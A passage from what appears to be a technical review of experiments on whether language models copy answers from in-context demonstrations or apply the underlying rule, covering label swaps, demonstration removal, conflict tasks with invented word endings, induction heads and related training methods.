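Adding the equations gives 1 + *c* = 1.647, so *c* is about 65%, which makes *b* about 74%. For GPT-NeoX, *c* is about 76%. The GPT-J estimates assume that the model copies correct and wrong labels equally often, which may not be true because a wrong label conflicts with the review.

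Lyu and colleagues' way of computing predictions may also have encouraged copying. They used the "channel" method, which chooses the label that makes the query's text most probable, instead of the label that is most probable given the text. Language models tend to repeat passages from earlier in a prompt, so the review probably becomes much more likely after the label it was first paired with.

Lyu and colleagues found a similar effect with demonstrations that merely resembled the query. When they chose the demonstrations at random, replacing the correct labels with random ones lowered GPT-J's accuracy on the customer reviews only from 84.4% to 82.3%. Random labels lowered accuracy much more when they used the demonstrations nearest to the query. This comparison controls for distance and helps explain Min and colleagues' random-label result.

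Similar text with unreliable labels can even be worse than unrelated text. Lyu and colleagues took sentences from a large text collection and gave them random labels. GPT-J's accuracy on the customer reviews was 77.8% with unrelated sentences and 62.1% with the sentences nearest to the query. Accuracy also fell on two sets of film reviews, by 7 and 11 points, but rose slightly on two tasks with five labels. Their method, *Z-ICL*, reduces copying by using the sentences next to the nearest ones in the collection and labeling them with synonyms, such as "good" where the model has to answer "great". With both changes, accuracy on the customer reviews was 80.1%.

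Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023), in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, also repeated the query in the prompt but came to a more cautious conclusion. They gave Llama, Llama 2 and Falcon models ten labelled film reviews, with the query among them once, four times or not at all. The labels were either correct, all reversed or replaced with arbitrary symbols. A single repeat raised accuracy with reversed and arbitrary labels, but accuracy was not perfect with any of the three kinds of label. With four repeats, it was perfect with all three.

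These results are compatible with those of Lyu and colleagues, since GPT-J also ignored the wrong label on about a quarter of the reviews. The two tests also measure different things. In the test by Kossen and colleagues, the label on the repeated review followed the same rule as the other labels, so copying it and applying the rule gave the same answer. Their test shows that a model doesn't always look up an answer that is in the prompt. Testing whether the model follows the one matching demonstration or the rule requires a label that breaks the rule.

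Both prompts are also unnatural. People rarely answer a question and then ask it again, and four identical reviews with the same label may look like an instruction to repeat that label. Kossen and colleagues suggest that ignoring a single match can be sensible if some labels might be wrong. A high copying rate in such a prompt shows that a model can be led to copy, but it is a poor estimate of how often the model copies from ordinary retrieved demonstrations.

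Random labels cause a different problem. Kossen and colleagues point out that a capable model might infer that the answers in the prompt are random and answer randomly too. Accuracy would then fall even if the model did not use the pairing of inputs with labels. Consistently swapping labels avoids this because the labels still follow a rule.

### Swapping labels on retrieved demonstrations

The audit by Mishra and colleagues uses newer models and ordinary retrieved texts. Its three datasets contain news reports of protests in the United States (10 demonstrations per prompt), reports of political violence in Pakistan (20), and sentences from party manifestos (8). The demonstrations were chosen using sentence embeddings.

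One query is the manifesto sentence "As the economy improves, Plaid Cymru believes that everyone should benefit." All eight sentences retrieved for it also name Plaid Cymru, a Welsh party, but they have six different labels. The gold label, for market regulation, appears only on the fourth. The 7-billion-parameter Mistral model answered with the label for economic growth, the same label as the nearest sentence. It may have copied that label or chosen it because the query mentions a growing economy. Relabelling the nearest sentence and asking again would help show which.

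Mishra and colleagues made such a change on a larger scale. In each dataset they swapped two common labels, such as "protest" and "rally", wherever they appeared in the demonstrations. They kept the query, the retrieved texts and their order the same. The fixed order matters because Kossen and colleagues found that labels nearer the query have more influence. Mishra and colleagues then counted how many of the texts that a model had originally given one of the two labels now received the other. They also repeated the test with a prompt that included the codebook, whose category definitions they left unchanged.

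| Model and prompt | Manifestos | Protests | Political violence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, demonstrations only | 45% | 64% | 70% |
| Mistral 7B, with codebook | 26% | 44% | 65% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, demonstrations only | 71% | 69% | 89% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, with codebook | 9% | 20% | 79% |

Without the codebook, the larger model followed the swapped labels more often than the smaller one. With the codebook, the larger model mostly used the labels' original meanings for manifestos and protests, but not for political violence. The prompts for political violence had the most demonstrations, and on average 76% of them shared one label, compared with 53% for manifestos. A definition may be less able to outweigh the demonstrations when more of them share a label, though the datasets differ in many other ways.

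The labels in the demonstrations clearly affected the answers, but this doesn't show that the models copied them. If the labels "protest" and "rally" are swapped throughout, the demonstrations teach a consistent new rule, and a model that generalises from them should also swap its answers. Changing only the label of the closest demonstration would be a better test of copying. A model that copies from its nearest match would follow the changed label, while a model that uses the whole set would mostly follow the other labels.

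Mishra and colleagues also changed the definitions and the demonstrations separately. They swapped the definitions of two labels and scored the models against the new meanings using weighted F1, which averages the F1 of each category in proportion to its size. Llama scored 0.39 on political violence when the demonstrations kept their old labels, and 0.79 when the same demonstrations had labels that matched the new definitions. Relabeling them this way raised the score by 0.11 to 0.40 across both models and all datasets.

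Label names can interfere with such tests, because a model has already learned a meaning for "protest" in training. Mishra and colleagues tested this by replacing the names with neutral identifiers while the definitions and demonstrations still disagreed. Mistral's score against the new definitions rose from 0.22 to 0.48 for protests, but only from 0.37 to 0.40 for political violence. Familiar names therefore explain much of Mistral's failure to apply the new definitions in the protest dataset, but little of it in the political violence dataset.

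Accuracy can also be too coarse to detect the effect of a label change. Kossen and colleagues randomised an increasing share of the labels on film reviews in prompts for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2. The probability the model gave to the correct label had already fallen when 20% of the labels were random, but accuracy stayed about the same until more than half were. With all the labels random and the prompt as full as possible (140 reviews), accuracy was almost 35 points lower than with correct labels. An experiment with only a few wrong labels could therefore show no change in accuracy even though the model used the labels.

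### Removing the closest demonstrations

Relabelling leaves the similar texts in the prompt, while removing them tests whether the model needs them at all. Zou, Khalifa and Wang (2024), in *On Many-Shot In-Context Learning for Long-Context Evaluation*, removed either the most similar or the least similar tenth of the demonstrations, according to BM25. They did this for seven prompt lengths, from 1,000 to 64,000 tokens, and defined the sample learning ratio as:

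sample learning ratio = average over the seven lengths of (score without the least similar tenth ÷ score without the most similar tenth)

Both prompts lose the same share of their demonstrations, so each serves as a control for the other. If a model scores 80% without the least similar tenth and 64% without the most similar tenth, the ratio at that length is 1.25. A ratio near 1 means it makes little difference which tenth is removed.

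Across six models, the ratio was high for classification tasks with many labels, such as sorting bank customers' requests, and somewhat lower for classifying relations between people in a dialogue. It was also high for identifying the shape that a string of drawing commands produces, which resembles classification because the answer is one of a few shapes. For mathematics, summarisation and most reasoning tasks, it was close to 1.

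In classification, removing similar demonstrations may also remove the gold label from the prompt. Zou and colleagues therefore ran a second test, replacing the most similar demonstrations with the most dissimilar ones that had the same labels. Classification still had higher ratios than the other tasks, so missing labels cannot be the main reason for the difference. The models evidently needed inputs that resembled the query. The models could have used these inputs to copy a label or to find the boundary between categories, and the ratio is the same in both cases.

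A ratio near 1 can mean that a task requires learning from all the demonstrations, as Zou and colleagues interpret it, or that the model ignores all of them. The second explanation is plausible for some of the reasoning tasks, where adding demonstrations did not consistently improve scores. Testing the model without demonstrations would distinguish the two cases.

The length of the examples may also have pulled some ratios towards 1, because removing a tenth of a small set of examples can leave the prompt almost unchanged. A summarisation example takes up around 600 tokens, so the three shortest prompts held fewer than ten examples, and a tenth of them was less than one. A bank-request example has only about 13 tokens, so even the shortest prompt had several to remove.

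Ratios also hide the size of the effect. A fall from 10% to 8% gives the same ratio as a fall from 80% to 64%, 1.25, but affects an eighth as many queries. Reporting the difference in percentage points alongside the ratio shows the size of the effect.

When Mishra and colleagues excluded demonstrations with a cosine similarity to the query of 0.85 or more, F1 changed by at most 0.008, so near-duplicates can't account for most of the benefit of retrieval. However, an average over all queries can hide a large effect on a few. If only 5% of the queries had near-duplicates and their scores fell by 0.16, the average would fall by 0.008. Comparing only the queries whose prompts changed is more informative.

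Excluding sentences from the same manifesto as the query made much more difference. Mistral scored 0.404 with the codebook alone, 0.551 with the nearest demonstrations and 0.483 with the nearest demonstrations from other manifestos. The exclusion removed 0.068 of the 0.147 gained from retrieval, or about 46%. For the larger Llama model, it removed about 54% of the gain. Sentences from one manifesto share a party, a style and often a topic, as in the Plaid Cymru example, and this test cannot show which of these helped.

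Removal can also understate how much a model relies on the demonstration nearest to the query. If the pool has many equally useful demonstrations, the model may use the next closest and score almost as well. Removing more demonstrations in steps would reveal this, because accuracy would fall once the good substitutes ran out.

### Removing target items

Removing a whole demonstration takes away its subject, wording and answer at once. To test target overlap more directly, a researcher can replace one item of the gold answer and leave the rest of the demonstration unchanged. For example, if the task is to list the drugs in a patient's notes, the researcher could replace aspirin with another drug in both the notes and the answer of a demonstration.

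Suppose a researcher does this for 200 queries. The model lists the gold drug for 160 of them with the original demonstrations, for 124 when the researcher replaces the gold drug in the demonstrations, and for 154 when the researcher replaces an irrelevant drug instead. Replacing the gold drug lowers the rate by 18 percentage points and replacing an irrelevant drug lowers it by 3, so about 15 points depend on the gold drug being in the demonstrations. In the 124 cases where the model lists the gold drug without seeing it in the demonstrations, it could have found the drug in the query's own notes or guessed it from the patient's condition.

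The 15-point difference does not show that the model copies blindly. The model might recognise the drug in the query more easily after seeing it in a demonstration, but still have to work out where it belongs. The new drug must also be a plausible treatment for the condition in the demonstration. If the patient takes warfarin for diabetes, the model might do worse because the prompt no longer makes medical sense.

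An older experiment on translation removed single words in steps. *Dictionary-based Phrase-level Prompting of Large Language Models for Machine Translation* (Ghazvininejad, Gonen and Zettlemoyer, 2023) added dictionary hints to the prompt, for example that the Indonesian word "membatasi" can mean "limiting", "restrict" or "limit". Besides these hints, which are not demonstrations, every prompt had the same four solved translations. The model was OPT, an open model from 2022 with 175 billion weights, trained mostly on English data.

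In one experiment, coverage was the share of distinct words in the input text that had a dictionary entry. Deleting random entries lowered it in steps of 5 percentage points. Translation quality rose consistently with coverage for both language pairs, English and Indonesian and English and Malay.

| Direction | Coverage of the full dictionary | BLEU without hints | BLEU with the full dictionary |
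|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesian to English | 36.0% | 31.3 | 32.2 |
| English to Indonesian | 39.6% | 16.0 | 18.2 |
| Malay to English | 32.4% | 27.1 | 28.8 |
| English to Malay | 36.9% | 11.0 | 13.0 |

In the Kalamang and Ladin studies, sentences or prompts with higher coverage may also have differed in other ways. In this experiment, entries were deleted at random and the sentences stayed the same, so the extra hints must have caused the improvement. This is stronger evidence than a correlation for the claim that vocabulary in the prompt helps, although the gains are only about 1 to 2 BLEU points.

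The hints helped only above a certain level of coverage, which was 20% from Indonesian to English and 5% to 10% in the other directions. Below that, the few remaining hints may have distracted the model, or the longer format may itself have hurt performance. Ghazvininejad and colleagues used a prompt without the hint section as their baseline, so the comparison cannot separate these two explanations. A better control would keep the hint section but fill it with words that are not in the sentence.

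It would also be useful to remove gold items from the demonstrations gradually. If accuracy falls in proportion to the number of items removed, the model probably takes each item from the prompt separately. If accuracy falls sharply after the first removal, the answer may depend on one complete match. In either case, the model can recall the missing items from training unless they are invented words.

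### Rewording the problem and keeping the solution

The opposite approach is to keep a useful solution in the prompt and remove the wording it shares with the query. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The Generalization Spectrum*, did this with 64 programming competition problems. Each prompt had one demonstration, consisting of a problem, the reasoning that solves it and a working Python program.

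In one of the original problems, a girl has to get through a maze made of two rows of cells. Cells turn into lava and back, and after each change the program must print whether a path is open. In the reworded version, a maintenance trolley has to cross two parallel railway lines while segments close and reopen. The stories are different, but the same program solves both problems.

GPT-5.2 wrote the new stories. Gemini 3 Pro checked that each one still described the same task, then solved it without seeing the original. Rewriting lowered the average cosine similarity between the two problem texts from 1 to 0.51, compared with 0.35 for unrelated problems.

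Qwen3-4B-Thinking, a small reasoning model, made eight attempts at each problem. The pass rate is the share of attempts whose program passes all the tests.

| Query compared with the matching demonstration | No demonstration | Matching demonstration | Random demonstration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same problem, in Python | 0.26 | 0.65 | 0.21 |
| Same problem, in C++ | 0.24 | 0.57 | 0.17 |
| New story, same solution | 0.29 | 0.63 | 0.21 |
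| Different problem, same category | 0.24 | 0.17 | unclear |
| Unrelated problem | 0.22 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The demonstration helped almost as much with a new story (a gain of 0.34) as with the identical problem (0.39), so shared wording was not essential to the benefit. The same was true for a second model, an 8-billion-parameter Llama trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, whose pass rate on the reworded problems rose from 0.16 to 0.63.

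When the example was a problem from the same category, such as another one about paths through a network, the pass rate fell from 0.24 to 0.17. The size of this fall is uncertain because, with only 64 problems, each rate has a standard error of about 0.05, and another comparison in the paper shows a fall from 22.5% to 10.0%. Random demonstrations also lowered the pass rate in the other rows, which suggests that any long, unhelpful solution does some harm.

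A random demonstration would also be the right control for the category row, but its published pass rate is inconsistent. Zhang and colleagues give the rate as 0.06 and describe it as a fall of 0.06 from 0.24, which would leave 0.18. Sharing a category made no difference if 0.18 is correct, but if 0.06 is correct, a demonstration from the same category did better than a random one and still worse than no demonstration.

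These results partly disagree with those of Shekar and colleagues, who found a reliable gain only when the retrieved problem was nearly identical to the query. In both studies, problems that shared only a general method brought no gain. But the reworded programming problems were far from identical in wording, yet their demonstrations still helped greatly. For Qwen3-4B-Thinking, whether the solution in the prompt would work for the query apparently mattered more than how similar the two texts looked.

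Surface similarity still matters for *finding* such a demonstration. When Zhang and colleagues retrieved demonstrations with sentence embeddings, they found the match for only 47.5% of the reworded problems, and the pass rate was 0.44. If the other problems had been solved at the random-demonstration rate of 0.21, the expected pass rate would be 0.475 × 0.63 + 0.525 × 0.21, or 0.41, close to the observed figure. A language model that read all 64 candidate problems always found the match, and the pass rate rose to 0.64. An embedding-based overlap score would have ranked many of the most useful demonstrations below others.

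The model also didn't always recognise that the demonstration applied. When the prompt contained only the program, the pass rate on reworded problems was 64.4%. Stating that the solution logic was identical raised it to 71.7%, and adding an outline of the algorithm raised it further to 80.1%. Neither addition helped with problems that shared only a category with the demonstration.

The experiment is evidence against dependence on shared wording, but it doesn't show how the model used the solution. The original program still passes every test of the reworded problem, so a model could succeed by recognising the match and returning that program unchanged. The reworded problems also keep the original input and output format, which gives the model another clue to the match.

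The C++ results rule out word-for-word copying for that version of the task, since a Python program would not compile. But the model could still have translated the solution step by step. To test for more than reuse, a researcher could change one rule so that the old program fails, for example by letting the trolley pass through one closed segment. A model that understood the solution could adapt it, while one that only reused it would give the answers to the old problem.

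## Tasks where copying and applying the rule give different answers

In a conflict task, copying and applying the rule give different answers on every query. Changing a rule so that the demonstrated program fails would turn the trolley problem into such a task. Ordinary test sets contain too few queries of this kind. Suppose the closest demonstration has the gold answer for 80 of 100 queries. A model that copies and a model that applies the rule both get those 80 right, so only the other 20 can distinguish the two models, and those 20 may be unusual in other ways.

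A score clearly below chance on these tasks is also a sign that the model is following the wrong rule. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) uses sequences of three symbols, where the answer is normally the last symbol, but if the last symbol repeats the first, the answer is the middle one. The answer to "a, b, a" is therefore "b", but a model that has learned only to repeat the last symbol answers "a". With 50 possible symbols, random guessing would be right on 2% of these exceptions, while the repeating model would never be right.

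### Invented words with two endings

Yang and colleagues built their conflict task from made-up words. Each prompt defines four endings, one per line. In one prompt, -il means "small", -or means "big", -um means "one" and -nak means "many". Three more lines show words with two endings, and the query requires the fourth combination on a new word, "wug".

| | one (-um) | many (-nak) |
|---|---|---|
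| **small (-il)** | gib-il-um | vok-il-nak |
| **big (-or)** | zud-or-um | wug-? |

Applying the definitions gives "wug-or-nak". Yang and colleagues count "zud-or-um" as the closest example because it shares the first requested attribute, "big". Copying that example's endings gives "wug-or-um". The words, endings and missing combination change with every prompt, so a model can't recall the answer from training.

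The copying probability compares the probabilities that the model gives to these two answers:

P(copy) = p(copied answer) ÷ [p(copied answer) + p(correct answer)]

If a model gives "wug-or-um" a probability of 0.12 and "wug-or-nak" a probability of 0.03, P(copy) is 0.12 ÷ (0.12 + 0.03), or 0.80. This leaves out everything else the model might write, which here has a probability of 0.85. Yang and colleagues therefore also report how often the correct form ranks first among the four possible combinations of endings (25% by chance) and how often the model writes the correct form without being given options.

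### Which models copy

Six of the 17 models had a P(copy) of at least 0.70, eight had 0.30 or less, and three were in between. The table shows eight of the 17.

| Model (billions of parameters) | P(copy) | Correct form ranks first | Writes the correct form | Writes the copied form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia (0.4) | 0.91 | 3% | 1% | 13% |
| Pythia (12) | 0.80 | 7% | 3% | 47% |
| Qwen2.5 (0.5) | 0.86 | 1% | 0% | 7% |
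| Qwen2.5 (1.5) | 0.49 | 17% | 4% | 3% |
| Qwen2.5 (7) | 0.02 | 95% | 72% | 0% |
| OLMo-2 (7) | 0.21 | 69% | 30% | 4% |
| Qwen3 (1.7) | 0.09 | 86% | 43% | 1% |
| Qwen3 (8) | 0.00 | 100% | 93% | 0% |

The largest Pythia model strongly prefers the copy, while a Qwen3 model one-seventh its size strongly prefers the rule, so size alone does not explain the split. Size does seem to matter within the Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and OLMo-2 families, where P(copy) falls steadily as models get larger, but this does not happen in Pythia. The Pythia models date from 2023 and were trained on only about 300 billion tokens, which may be too few for this task at any size. More training isn't always enough, though, since OLMoE-1B-7B, another open model, still preferred the copy after 5 trillion tokens.

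P(copy) measures which of two answers a model favours, even if the model would rarely produce either. The smallest Qwen2.5 model has a P(copy) of 0.86, but it wrote the copied form only 7% of the time. In 75% of cases it stopped after one ending.

Deleting lines from the prompt confirmed that the closest example caused the preference for the copied form. With the full prompt, Pythia 1.4B typically gave the copied form about eight times the probability of the correct one. Without the two lines of the closest example, the copied form was about a third as probable as the correct one. Deleting two unrelated lines of similar length changed little.

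### How the preference changes during training

To find out which part of the prompt controls the answer, Yang and colleagues blocked the model's attention to one part at a time, leaving the text in place. They measured how much this changed the relative probability of the two answers. If blocking the copied ending (-um) has a larger effect than blocking the requested value ("many"), the closest example has more control over the answer than the query does.

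They applied this test to OLMo-2-7B at many points in its training. Between 336 and 630 billion tokens, the requested value began to influence the model's answer more than the closest example did. The correct form still ranked first on fewer than 25% of prompts, the chance level, until about 1.5 trillion tokens, or 1.8 trillion on a second set of prompts. The model did not write the correct form on even 15% of prompts until about 3.6 trillion tokens.

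This order is common but not universal. In an older OLMo model, accuracy passed chance at 1.6 trillion tokens, but the balance of control stayed around zero until 2.3 trillion. When short codes replaced the word endings, both changes came at about the same time in OLMo-2-7B. They also came together, within about 20 training steps, when the researchers trained Pythia 1.4B directly on the task.

Discouraging copying did not produce the correct answer. In SmolLM2-360M, a small open model, Yang and colleagues picked the ten attention heads that contributed most to the copied answer and trained the model with a penalty on those heads' attention to the copied ending. That attention fell almost to zero, but the model still never wrote the correct form.

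Training on this kind of problem worked much better. The researchers continued training the larger SmolLM2-1.7B but replaced 3% of the text with documents that define endings and then ask for combinations. After 50 million tokens, P(copy) had fallen from 0.82 to nearly zero, and the model wrote the correct form on 56% of prompts.

The new skill was narrow. Similar training gave five models with 7 to 8 billion parameters near-perfect scores on the invented words but no overall gain on other tests of combining rules. Practice on exercises that define a label and then use it raised SmolLM2-1.7B's accuracy with made-up labels by 17.6 points on a set of questions sorted by type, but didn't change its scores on the invented words. A model's score on one conflict task is therefore a poor guide to its score on another.

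### Queries that break a pattern

In a different kind of conflict, all the demonstrations share a pattern that the query breaks. Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, tested two versions on models at many points in their training. In the repetitive version, every demonstration has the same answer. Three equations might all have the solution 83, while the query, −25 = −41 + a, has the solution 16. In the successive version, the answers count upwards:

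> 8 − 7 = 1
>
> 1 + 1 = 2
>
> 192 − 189 = 3
>
> 68 − 60 = ?

A model answers 4 if it continues the pattern and 8 if it does the subtraction. Wen and colleagues compared the probabilities of the two answers, so a model couldn't fail just by phrasing its answer badly.

The 7-billion-parameter OLMo3 model tended strongly to follow the pattern, and its accuracy on a letter-counting task stayed near 0% throughout training. The 32-billion-parameter model gave the correct answer more often, but not reliably. It scored 81% after 2.17 trillion training tokens, 0% after 2.19 trillion and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion, while its scores on ordinary tests stayed stable throughout training. Averaging the weights of five neighbouring checkpoints reduced these swings but did not remove them.

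Only the repetitive version tests copying in the strict sense. In the successive version, the wrong answer, 4, is not the answer to any demonstration, so a count of matching answers would miss the error. The demonstrations fit "add one to the last answer" as well as they fit "do the arithmetic", so a model that answers 4 has generalised, but from the wrong feature.

The two studies give opposite impressions of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo3. On the invented words, the released model has a P(copy) of 0.05 and ranks the correct form first on 83% of prompts. Its accuracy had passed the 25% chance level after about 1.3 trillion training tokens. It can therefore be misleading to call a model a copier or a generaliser without naming the task.

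### Induction heads and training without copying

Much of what researchers know about copying inside language models concerns induction heads, which are attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and raise the probability of the token that followed it. If "Harry Potter" appears in a story, an induction head makes "Potter" more likely the next time "Harry" appears. In a prompt of film reviews, "positive" or "negative" follows every earlier "Sentiment:", so the same mechanism would favour repeating one of those labels.

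Induction heads appear suddenly in training, at about the time when models get much better at using earlier text. Some researchers inferred that in-context learning in general develops from them. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues tested this in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025) by reducing how much training rewards copying. Their method, HAPAX, leaves a token out of the training loss if it has already followed the same preceding token earlier in the text, because an induction head could have predicted it. This excluded 31.7% of the tokens. They trained a one-billion-parameter model this way and an ordinary model on the same text for comparison.

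The method reduced copying. After 5,000 training steps, the ordinary model could continue a repeated random sequence 93.7% of the time, and the HAPAX model could do so 13.3% of the time. A third model, with the same number of tokens left out at random, scored 93.5%, so the drop came from which tokens were left out, not how many. At some point during training, 12 of the ordinary model's 128 attention heads strongly matched repeated text, compared with one in the HAPAX model.

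Şahin and colleagues then gave both models 34 tasks that require an answer not copied from the prompt. For example, the answer to "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:" is "Cairo". Some tasks have few possible answers, so a demonstration can contain the gold answer by chance. The researchers therefore ran a second version without such demonstrations.

| Tasks | Ordinary model | Ordinary model, gold answer excluded | HAPAX | HAPAX, gold answer excluded |
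|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic (8) | 28.6% | 25.7% | 27.3% | 31.7% |
| Word forms and other linguistic tasks (4) | 30.3% | 30.3% | 39.8% | 39.9% |
| Factual knowledge (11) | 18.1% | 12.4% | 18.8% | 21.4% |
| Word translation (8) | 4.3% | 4.3% | 6.1% | 6.1% |
| Whole sentences (3) | 39.2% | 4.7% | 9.4% | 18.1% |
| All (34) | 20.6% | 15.1% | 19.5% | 22.1% |

Excluding the gold answer lowered the ordinary model's average by 5.5 points, which suggests that the model had been getting some answers by copying. More than half of that drop came from the three tasks with whole sentences, where its accuracy fell from 39.2% to 4.7%.

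The second version also favours HAPAX. A model that learns to avoid repetition tends to avoid answers it has just seen, which helps when all of them are wrong. That would explain why HAPAX's average rose from 19.5% to 22.1%. The fairest comparison is on the linguistic and translation tasks, where excluding the gold answer made almost no difference. HAPAX did better on both, so strong induction heads don't seem to be necessary for this kind of in-context learning.

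The conclusion applies to small models with little training, and many of their scores are very low. Answers such as "Cairo" also depend on what the model remembers, because the demonstrations only show which fact to recall. HAPAX was much worse at predicting ordinary text, where repetition is common.

Yang and colleagues took the opposite approach, disrupting the 16 strongest induction heads in two Pythia models, and got a compatible result. The models' accuracy at writing combinations shown in the prompt fell from 66% to 26% in one case and from 81% to 56% in the other. Their accuracy at writing the missing combination rose only slightly, from 3% to 7% and from 5% to 11%. Copying and generalising evidently rely on partly different components, and weakening copying does little to improve generalising.

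### Removing neurons that favour copying

Ali and colleagues improved accuracy by suppressing copying. They used vowel-counting prompts in which neither demonstration had the gold answer, so any copied answer was wrong. They estimated how much each neuron shifted probability from the gold answer to the demonstrated ones using integrated gradients, a method that raises a neuron's weights from zero to their normal values in small steps and adds up the effects. They then zeroed the weights of the highest-scoring neurons in one layer, usually 3% to 8% of the neurons in that layer, and tested the models on 18 other tasks.

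Removing the chosen neurons sometimes produced very large gains in small models. With two demonstrations, it raised OPT-1.3B's accuracy at changing letters to lower case from 24% to 83%. With one demonstration, it raised GPT2-Small's accuracy at changing them to upper case from 24% to 53%. However, removing the same number of random neurons from GPT2-Small raised accuracy to 34%, so about a third of that gain may be unrelated to copying. In OPT-350M, removing the chosen neurons raised accuracy from 24% to 51%, while removing random ones didn't help.

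For Llama 3 8B, one of the newer models in the study, the gains were 0 to 3 points on six groups of tasks from another test. When the model counted objects with four demonstrations, the share of its errors that were copies fell from 24% to 15%. The model also got worse at predicting ordinary text. Its perplexity, which measures how poorly a model does this, rose by 12%, the largest increase in the study, compared with less than 2% for most of the other models.

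Removing these neurons also slightly improved performance on tasks that require exact copying, by 2 points each for Llama 3 8B. So the neurons don't seem to control copying in general. They may promote copying from the wrong place or interfere with recognising the task.

These results seem to contradict those of Yang and colleagues, but the models differed in whether they could already do the task. With two demonstrations and all its neurons intact, GPT2-Small changed letters to upper case with 96% accuracy. It already had the ability, but one demonstration wasn't enough to elicit it. SmolLM2-360M had no such ability with the invented words. Suppressing copying probably helps when a model can already produce the right answer, but does little otherwise.

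### Training on similar demonstrations

Developers sometimes fine-tune a model on prompts that contain demonstrations, so that it learns to use them. *Contrast Matters* (Malu, Malu and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of choosing those demonstrations. It tested four open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on translation from English into four languages, database queries and semantic parsing.

Models trained with random demonstrations became worse at using related ones. Their translation quality was almost the same whether or not the prompt contained a close match. Models trained with the most similar demonstrations made good use of close matches, but when the prompt had none, they usually did worse than the other models. They also copied more, similar to the "over-copying" Levy and colleagues had described.

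Malu and colleagues recommend training on a mix of three kinds of prompt: those with only random demonstrations, those with only similar ones, and those with one similar demonstration among random ones. They also add a paraphrase of the training query, with its correct answer, to some prompts. This exposes the model to prompts in which a close match is useful and the other demonstrations are irrelevant. In translation, the resulting model was among the best at high similarity and competitive at low similarity, and it copied less than the model trained only on similar demonstrations.

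To measure "blind" copying, Malu and colleagues put a paraphrase of the query in the prompt and shuffled the answers so that none was paired with its own question. The copy score is the output's highest similarity to any answer except the one now paired with the paraphrase. The query's correct translation is still in the prompt, paired with an unrelated sentence, so a model that translates well also gets a high copy score. This flaw probably doesn't explain the main difference, because the models trained on random demonstrations relied most on their own knowledge and still had lower copy scores. Malu and colleagues describe the measure as a stress test, not an estimate of copying in normal use.

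The study also shows how much the correlation between overlap and accuracy can depend on training. With the same test sentences and demonstrations, one fine-tuned model would show almost no relation between similarity and quality, while another would show a clear positive one. The two models with a positive relation, one trained on similar demonstrations and the other on mixed ones, differed in how much they copied.

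### From invented tasks to natural ones

A conflict task shows what a model does when copying and the rule give different answers, but not how often that happens in practice. If a model copies in 80% of conflicts, copying lowers its accuracy by up to 16 points on a test where 20% of the queries are conflicts, but by at most 1.6 points where 2% are. Estimating this loss requires the opportunity and wrong-copy counts from the model's actual prompts.

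Natural language adds difficulties unrelated to copying. Yang and colleagues repeated their test with real noun endings from Southern Quechua, an Andean language. When they separated the endings with hyphens, the models ranked much as before, and the best four put the correct form first on 83% to 100% of prompts. With normal spelling, Qwen3-8B did so on only 42%, and eight other models on 1% to 10%. The rule was the same, but the tokeniser often merged the end of a word with its first ending, so the boundary between them was no longer clear in the models' input.

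Real demonstrations can also contain mistakes, and following a mistaken one can conflict with applying the right rule. *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning* (2026) asked models to infer an arithmetic operation from several examples, one of which had a wrong answer. That single example often misled them. Evidence from the models' internals suggests that they represent both the right rule and the wrong one, and sometimes fail to select the right one.

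In some tests, a model that learns the rule in the demonstrations and applies it to the query is wrong. In *When Context Misleads* (2026), the demonstrations follow an invented rule, but the query asks for the answer that is true in the real world. The main measure, the Reality Rate, is the share of real-world answers among those that match either the real-world rule or the invented one. Like P(copy), it leaves out all other answers, so 60 real-world answers, 20 that follow the invented rule and 20 others would give 60 ÷ 80, or 75%.

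Another kind of test makes the demonstrations' answers useless for the query. *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues, 2026) describes a walk through a grid with a fruit at every position. The model has to work out the layout from the order of the fruits and name the fruit two steps to the right of a given one. Each demonstration uses a different arrangement of fruits, so an answer copied from it would be right only by chance. Three Qwen3 models with 4 to 14 billion parameters did better with demonstrations than without them on all five kinds of grid. This suggests that the models generalised, but the test has no single "copied" answer, so it can't show how many of the remaining errors came from copying. Demonstrations of this kind also helped with more practical tasks, such as carrying out instructions on websites.

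### Evidence from stronger models

Most of the models so far have 12 billion parameters or fewer, and the largest has 32 billion. They are well behind the strongest current models. If the trend within Qwen3 continued, the strongest models would almost never prefer the copied ending, and the test could no longer distinguish between them. The larger OLMo3's sudden failures are a reason not to assume this for every task.

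*LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026) found evidence that models can follow invented language rules. GPT-4o, now an old model, and the open models in the study followed all but the hardest rule at least to some extent.

Newer models can still follow a familiar pattern where it doesn't apply. *The Riddle Riddle* (2026) compared ordinary riddles with similar questions that contain no trick. Claude Opus 4.6 got 98.8% of the riddles right but only 30.1% of the questions without a trick, because it often answered as if there were one. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 97.8% and 91.1%. The two models, both since replaced, did almost equally well on the riddles, so only the questions without a trick revealed the difference between them. The models learned the riddle pattern in training, not from demonstrations, so the result doesn't measure how much either one copies from its prompt.

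*Pigeonholing* (2026) tests frontier models on natural tasks more directly. It collects 50 answers to a question, puts one of them in the prompt as a suggestion from the user or as the model's own earlier answer, and collects 50 more. If that answer becomes more common, its presence in the prompt must be influencing the model. In another part of the study, the prompt contains incorrect solutions to programming problems, so a model that copies them fails.
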